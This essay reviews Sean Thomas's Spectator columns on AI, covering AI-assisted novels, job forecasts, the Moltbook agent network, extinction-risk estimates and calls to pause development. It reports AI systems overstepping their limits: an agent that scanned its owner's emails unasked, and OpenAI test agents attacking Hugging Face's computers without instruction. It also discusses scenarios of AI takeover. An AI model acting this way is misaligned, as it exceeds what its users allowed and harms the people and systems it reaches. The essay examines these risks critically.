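Thomas argues that the case means the end of writing whether the French literary establishment failed to recognise bad AI or a machine can write a prize-winning novel. He leaves out the possibility that the author wrote the book, or wrote most of it with some help. He had described the second possibility himself in May, when he predicted a period in which a good writer using AI would beat both an unaided writer and an unaided machine.

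The literary trade has no settled rule on AI. Philippe Jaenada, who won the Goncourt in November, said he had used AI in his novel, according to Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026). Another French prize is meant to celebrate AI-written novels, which Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, thinks sends exactly the wrong message. In September, Thomas had summed up the industry's policy as "it's fine unless you are caught". He also predicted that AI-written books would reach the bestseller list within two years, by September 2028. He didn't say whether a book would count if its author hid the use of AI.

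### Editors and lawyers

*The person who edited this will soon be redundant*, from spring 2024, begins with a comment Thomas says he always gets from readers: "Yawn. Wake me up when AI actually does something." He thinks they have a point, because AI had produced Shakespeare with odd fingers and videos of dogs typing in spacesuits, but nothing clearly about to replace a particular job. Now he believes he has found one. An editor presumably wrote the headline, which gives no date beyond "soon". The Spectator still had human editors, including Leith, two years later.

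*AI will kill all the lawyers*, from December 2025, relies on weaker evidence. In a Soho members' bar, Thomas talks to "James", a senior barrister in his mid fifties, who wants to stay anonymous because his whole profession would loathe him for what he is about to say. Thomas describes him as clever, moderate and until then sceptical about AI, and the column centres on his change of mind. A barrister is well placed to judge a machine's legal work, but much less well placed to say how many lawyers firms will hire, and readers can't check anything about him. English law also reserves some legal work for authorised people, including speaking for clients in most courts, so a machine that drafts a better argument doesn't automatically replace the barrister.

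Research only partly supports Thomas on jobs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including journalists and legal professionals, to official records of their pay and hours. It found that chatbots had made no significant difference to either in any of the occupations. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used American payroll records, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady.

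If that pattern reaches the law, trainees will lose out long before James does. Both studies are a better test of the 2024 column than of the one about lawyers, because they came out before the lawyers column and the models have improved a great deal since then. But neither study suggests that a whole profession is disappearing, and there were still editors and lawyers in December 2026.

Thomas himself offers a milder forecast in *Welcome to the age of centaurs*, from September 2026. Over dinner, "Liam", a businessman who once played chess at the highest level, tells him about centaur chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and says nobody thought it was cheating. Liam is the second anonymous friend Thomas has cited in ten months, but the history of chess is public. Strong players with computers did beat computers alone for some years, until the programs improved so much that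 human help stopped mattering. Thomas expects writing to go the same way, with people and AI working as a team only for a time, though that might be long enough for a lawyer of James's age to reach retirement.

### What he likes about AI

Thomas enjoys AI a great deal, though he expects it to end his profession and has warned that it could end the human species. He opens *It's time to make friends with AI*, from early 2023, by congratulating himself on his December forecast, and the headline invites readers to welcome what he had predicted. In *Is AI the biggest Brexit benefit?*, from spring 2024, he offers depressed supporters of Brexit a "ray of sunshine": Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which people in Britain could use while people in the European Union would find it "trickier". This advantage ended soon afterwards, when Anthropic launched Claude in the EU in May 2024.

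In 2025 he praised driverless taxis, and took Apple earphones to Naples to see whether they could translate Italian as people spoke it. These columns are closer to his travel writing than to his predictions. He goes somewhere, tries the machine and reports what happened, so his lack of technical training matters less.

He has also used AI to write part of a column. *Is it over for antiques dealers?*, from late 2025, begins with an estimate that AI now produces more of the internet's content than people do. Thomas then warns readers that what follows is "partly written by AI – in this case GPT5". He says he wants to prove that AI writing isn't always slop, meaning careless machine-made content, and certainly not on antiques. One column can't prove much, especially when its author chose the subject and decided what to keep. In September 2026 he reported that a chatbot had accused him of plagiarising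 the style of Sean Thomas.

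## His columns on superintelligence and human extinction

Thomas's columns on art, writing and jobs are about machines that can do particular kinds of work. His more alarming columns are about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Thomas expects AGI to lead to superintelligence, perhaps very quickly, because an AGI could improve itself.

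### A god and a beehive

In *Will we worship the AI?*, a column from the Christmas holidays of 2023, Thomas tries to imagine the world in fifteen or twenty years. He divides the change into three stages. First, AI does most tasks better and more cheaply than people, and jobs disappear, "first a trickle then a flood". Next, it does things in ways nobody expected, which might bring a cure for cancer or "terrible unexpected weapons". Finally, it does things only another AI can understand, for reasons it could not explain to us. People would then be like dogs trying to understand economics, and Thomas thinks they would fall to their knees.

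He relies here on an argument from his 2013 column on atheists, that human beings evolved to believe. He adds that an AI would have an advantage over existing gods because it would answer prayers.

Mystery alone seems unlikely to produce worship. Chess programs make moves that grandmasters struggle to explain, but nobody prays to them. Thomas makes a better argument in passing, when he imagines an AI that can crush people or make them live forever. People living under it would have good reason to beg it for favours, and that might look a lot like religion. Just before his closing joke about the holy birth of ChatGPT27, he imagines people praying that AI won't crush them from "spite, anger, or supreme indifference". Indifference is the serious possibility, since a machine with other aims could destroy people without hating them.

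Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser), opened on 28 January 2026. Within days it had about 1.5 million registered agents, some of which had founded what appeared to be a religion, called Crustafarianism. Thomas discussed it on Holy Smoke, The Spectator's religion podcast, and wrote about it in *Has AI finally developed consciousness?* (The Spectator, 2026).

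As usual, he tried the technology himself. He installed an agent and named it Lola. Overnight, without being asked, it scanned his emails and designed dashboards about his travels. Lola joined Moltbook and later told him, "Sean, I think I'm addicted to social media." On the headline's question, he thinks Moltbook "possibly" suggests emerging consciousness. He reasons that a single bee probably isn't conscious, but that consciousness is harder to dismiss in a beehive, and a crowd of agents may be similar.

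The comparison with a hive explains little, because nobody has settled whether a hive feels anything. Biologists call a hive a superorganism because its bees coordinate to do things that no bee could do alone, such as choosing a new nest. Moltbook had not even shown much coordination. Tech Brew (2026) reported that people seemed to have written or prompted a significant part of the content, and that many messages were identically worded, which looked like spam. The blog Ink in the Wires relays a count by the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents.

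Thomas reports this backlash and says nobody knows the truth. He also offers the mundane explanation that the bots talk this way because developers train most AIs heavily on Reddit, the discussion site that Moltbook resembles. In The Week's *Are AI bots conspiring against us?*, the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee likewise attributes their humanlike talk about religion and consciousness to training. Thomas's "possibly" is therefore too generous, though hard to disprove.

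Thomas also implies too close a link between consciousness and danger when he mentions Skynet, the machine in the *Terminator* films that becomes conscious and turns on mankind. A program can break into a company's computers without feeling anything. His main column on extinction, published seven months later, does not mention consciousness.

### Two comparisons with climate change

Thomas has twice argued at length that AI is a greater threat than climate change, first in *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, from early 2024. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. Thomas says that for some experts doom means "merely" that robots enslave us, while for many others it means the end of the species.

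He then prints a list of estimates from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, gives the lowest, at under 0.01 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, gives 10 per cent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives 10 to 25 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, gives more than 99 per cent. Thomas introduces them all as "true experts in the AI field". But the list also includes the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, a popular blogger and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. Thomas describes the commission as the American body monitoring AI safety, though its main work is consumer protection and competition.

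Thomas dismisses LeCun because LeCun scoffed at the idea that companies were close to turning text into video two days before OpenAI announced Sora, its text-to-video model. That is a fair reason to trust LeCun's forecasts less, but Thomas doesn't look for failed forecasts by anyone else on the list.

*AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (The Spectator, 4 September 2026) makes the same comparison with much more evidence. Thomas begins with a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. People had sent the drone there, but an onboard chip chose the final target. The attack is weak evidence about extinction, because the drone did roughly what its operators wanted. His better example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to.

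His tone on climate change has also softened. In 2024 he made fun of Greta Thunberg and David Attenborough and complained of endless lectures. In 2026, just after spending July under a heat dome in France, he accepted that climate change will kill many people and asked only for "proportion" in what newspapers print.

His explanation for public calm changed more. In 2024 he blamed ignorance and normalcy bias, which he defined as an inability to anticipate and respond to extraordinary events. In 2026 he contrasted superintelligence with climate change, which he said is a story people know how to tell, with sin, penance and a villain "in a Stetson". He added that everyone can do something small about climate change, such as using a "bag for life", but that there is no equivalent for superintelligence.

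The second explanation is better, partly because Thomas himself opens *Where will AI strike first?*, from earlier in 2026, with the claim that humans are "programmed to anticipate death, disaster and apocalypse". If he is right, people can imagine extraordinary events, but they need something concrete to picture, such as a monster or a flood.

On 8 September, four days after the climate column, a 27-year-old British researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely calculate the risk of extinction. These risk estimates had been public for years, but Coxon's resignation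 on grounds of conscience gave people a story that everybody could follow.

### Checking the sum

In a September column, Thomas cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the mean estimate of extinction risk was 14.4 per cent and the median 5 per cent. He argues that even a 5 per cent risk of everybody dying "very soon" is worse than a large death toll spread over decades.

Thomas copies the survey's figures correctly but presents them as the chance that everybody will die soon. Katja Grace and colleagues, who published the survey as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within the next 100 years. A researcher who answered 5 per cent might have been thinking of a world in 2110 where people were alive but no longer in charge.

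Amodei's 25 per cent has a similar problem. Thomas accurately reports it as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. But he has just written that no climatologist claimed a one in four chance of nobody being alive in 2040, so readers will naturally assume that Amodei did. ControlAI, a campaign group that Thomas praises in the column, has encouraged the same confusion. UnHerd (2026) reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the group, claiming that the bosses of AI companies see a 10 to 25 per cent chance of AI ending "all human life".

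Thomas never does the calculation he recommends. He cites the World Health Organization's estimate that climate change will kill an extra 250,000 people a year, which comes to 5 million over 20 years. The comparable figure for AI is the chance that everyone dies multiplied by the world's population of about 8 billion.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent (LeCun's upper limit) | 800,000 |
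| 0.06 per cent | 5 million, about the same as the climate figure |
| 5 per cent (the survey's median, if it all meant extinction) | 400 million |
| 14.4 per cent (the survey's mean, on the same assumption) | 1.15 billion |

On the median estimate, AI is 80 times worse than climate change. Correcting Thomas's mistakes narrows the gap. If half of the 5 per cent represents disempowerment without mass death, the AI figure falls to 200 million. If climate deaths continue at the same rate for the survey's full century, they reach 25 million. With both corrections, AI is still eight times worse. The WHO figure covers only some causes of death, such as heat and malaria, so the true climate toll could be higher, but it would have to be much higher to change the result.

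Thomas is wrong to say that the AI experts' most optimistic figure is "probably scarier" than the climatologists' worst. The most optimistic figure on Thomas's 2024 list is LeCun's, and by that figure climate change would kill at least six times as many people as AI. LeCun does not appear in the 2026 column.

The result depends entirely on the probabilities, and there are good reasons to distrust them. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting human extinction from AI, because it has never happened. The estimates on Thomas's list also differ by a factor of almost 10,000, and they don't all answer the same question. Hinton's 10 per cent was for extinction within 30 years if nobody regulates AI, while others gave no date or condition.

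Small changes in wording also affect the answers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, describes an earlier survey, from 2022, in which the typical researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI, the answer rose to 10 per cent. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be likelier than all of them together, and the inconsistency suggests that the estimates are not very precise.

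But even if the median were 80 times too high, AI would still match the climate figure. To reject the comparison on these terms, someone would have to believe that the chance of AI killing everyone is below about one in 1,600, which is a confident claim about such a new technology. The same calculation could make almost any imagined catastrophe look important, because it multiplies the probability by eight billion people. The case for taking this one seriously rests on who is worried and on what AI systems have already done. Hinton was still calling 10 per cent "a not unreasonable estimate" in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

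### Can anyone stop it?

Expected deaths also don't show whether attention would help. In 2024 Thomas saw "no way of stopping the march to AI". He wrote that if every Western company stopped, the Chinese or the Russians would carry on in secret, because whoever reaches AGI first will wield enormous power. If so, it is unclear what he wanted readers to do with their new fear.

His argument also undermines itself, because he says that the winner would enjoy this power for only "a few brief months" before the computers took over. A government that believed him would have good reason to want the race called off rather than try to win it. Rivals might not believe him or might not trust one another, but persuasion and inspection could help with that. Secrecy is also harder than he suggests, because training the largest models takes buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity,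 though better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given level of ability.

By September 2026 Thomas was writing admiringly about the campaign group ControlAI, whose plan, *A Narrow Path*, sets out measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. The group has three full-time advisers who brief the British parliament, and Thomas says it has gathered 125 signatories from several parties for a statement that recognises the extinction risk and calls for binding regulation. He complains that the press ignored the campaign and asks for more coverage. He doesn't say in the column whether the plan would work or how it would bind China, which was his own objection two years earlier.

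His next column on the subject, *Can we just stop AI?*, begins with Coxon's resignation. Thomas is struck that Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. Hubinger did say this, but he also said that "the risk from present models is low", according to the British radio station Gaydio. He was worried about AI that builds a smarter version of itself.

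A few days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging his industry to slow down. This was quite a reversal. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, had argued in January that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable, for much the same reason Thomas gave in 2024. He had also warned against thinking about the risks in a "quasi-religious way", which is a fair description of *Will we worship the AI?*

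Thomas responded with *Dario Amodei and the AI apocalypse alchemists*. He notes that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly supported Amodei, and raises the cynical explanation that OpenAI had just shelved its plan to sell shares to the public. He grants that none of this proves superintelligence is near, but still hears "the sound of something ominous". Other commentators wanted more from Amodei. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, points to his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

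Slowing down is easier to defend than the complete Western halt Thomas had imagined. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop making its models more capable, move the staff to safety and products, and resume training if its rivals don't follow. The company would lose some time if the attempt failed, but it would not hand the future to China. Irving concedes that such a conditional promise is hard for a company to make, because it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the pause was working. Even so, the proposal is a decent answer to Thomas, who in 2024 considered only a permanent halt.

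### Critics in the same magazine

The Spectator has published other people's worries about AI as well as Thomas's. It interviewed Nate Soares, whose book with Yudkowsky calls for an international treaty against superintelligence. Soares thinks countries should back the treaty with military force. In *The utter utopian unwisdom of AI bros* (2026), another Spectator columnist reads a biography of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and feels foreboding about the kind of men who make AI.

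Toby Young argued the opposite in The Spectator in May 2026, in *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria*. He had watched *Chasing Utopia*, a documentary about the warnings of Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive. Young thinks AGI is a long way off, and that the educated elite has lost interest in the climate and found a new apocalypse that will again provide committee jobs for people like themselves. He says that every new technology since the printing press has caused an elite panic, and that Al Gore wrongly predicted the Arctic's summer ice would be gone by 2014.

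Young and Thomas both dislike climate preaching but draw opposite conclusions from it. Young treats past false alarms as a reason to ignore the next one. Thomas replies in the opening of *Where will AI strike first?* that for thousands of years fear of the apocalypse could seem overwrought because humans could not destroy themselves. This answers the example of the printing press well, but it works less well against Gore, whose example shows that clever people can be badly wrong about dates. Thomas's own "very soon" deserves suspicion for the same reason.

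Thomas points out that many of the people warning about AI are selling it and have "every commercial reason to say something soothing". This counts against Young's picture of academics and failed politicians looking for a new role. The sellers could still have a subtler motive, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. He had just resigned, so he had less to gain than the executives did from saying so.

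Young's most practical argument is that companies don't need more regulation to make them careful, because a rogue chatbot that escaped from the laboratory would destroy the business. But OpenAI survived the attack on Hugging Face two months later. Nolan reports that the company took steps to pause training while it investigated, but began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Young's doubts about AGI are also less convincing now that the same general-purpose models write software and do original mathematics. He is more persuasive when he says that regulation can favour big companies over small ones, and that police use of AI threatens civil rights. Thomas doesn't answer either point in his columns on extinction, though both could be true and the risk of extinction still be real.

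The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls p(doom) a "pseudo-scientific" way for people to express the strength of a belief. That description is about right, though a belief can be worth hearing even if it isn't a measurement. A surgeon who puts a patient's risk of dying in an operation at one in ten may be guessing, but most patients would still want to know. Thomas treats the estimates this way when he says that even the low ones should frighten people. He is less careful when he tells readers to do the math, because multiplying a guess by eight billion people makes it look like a calculation.
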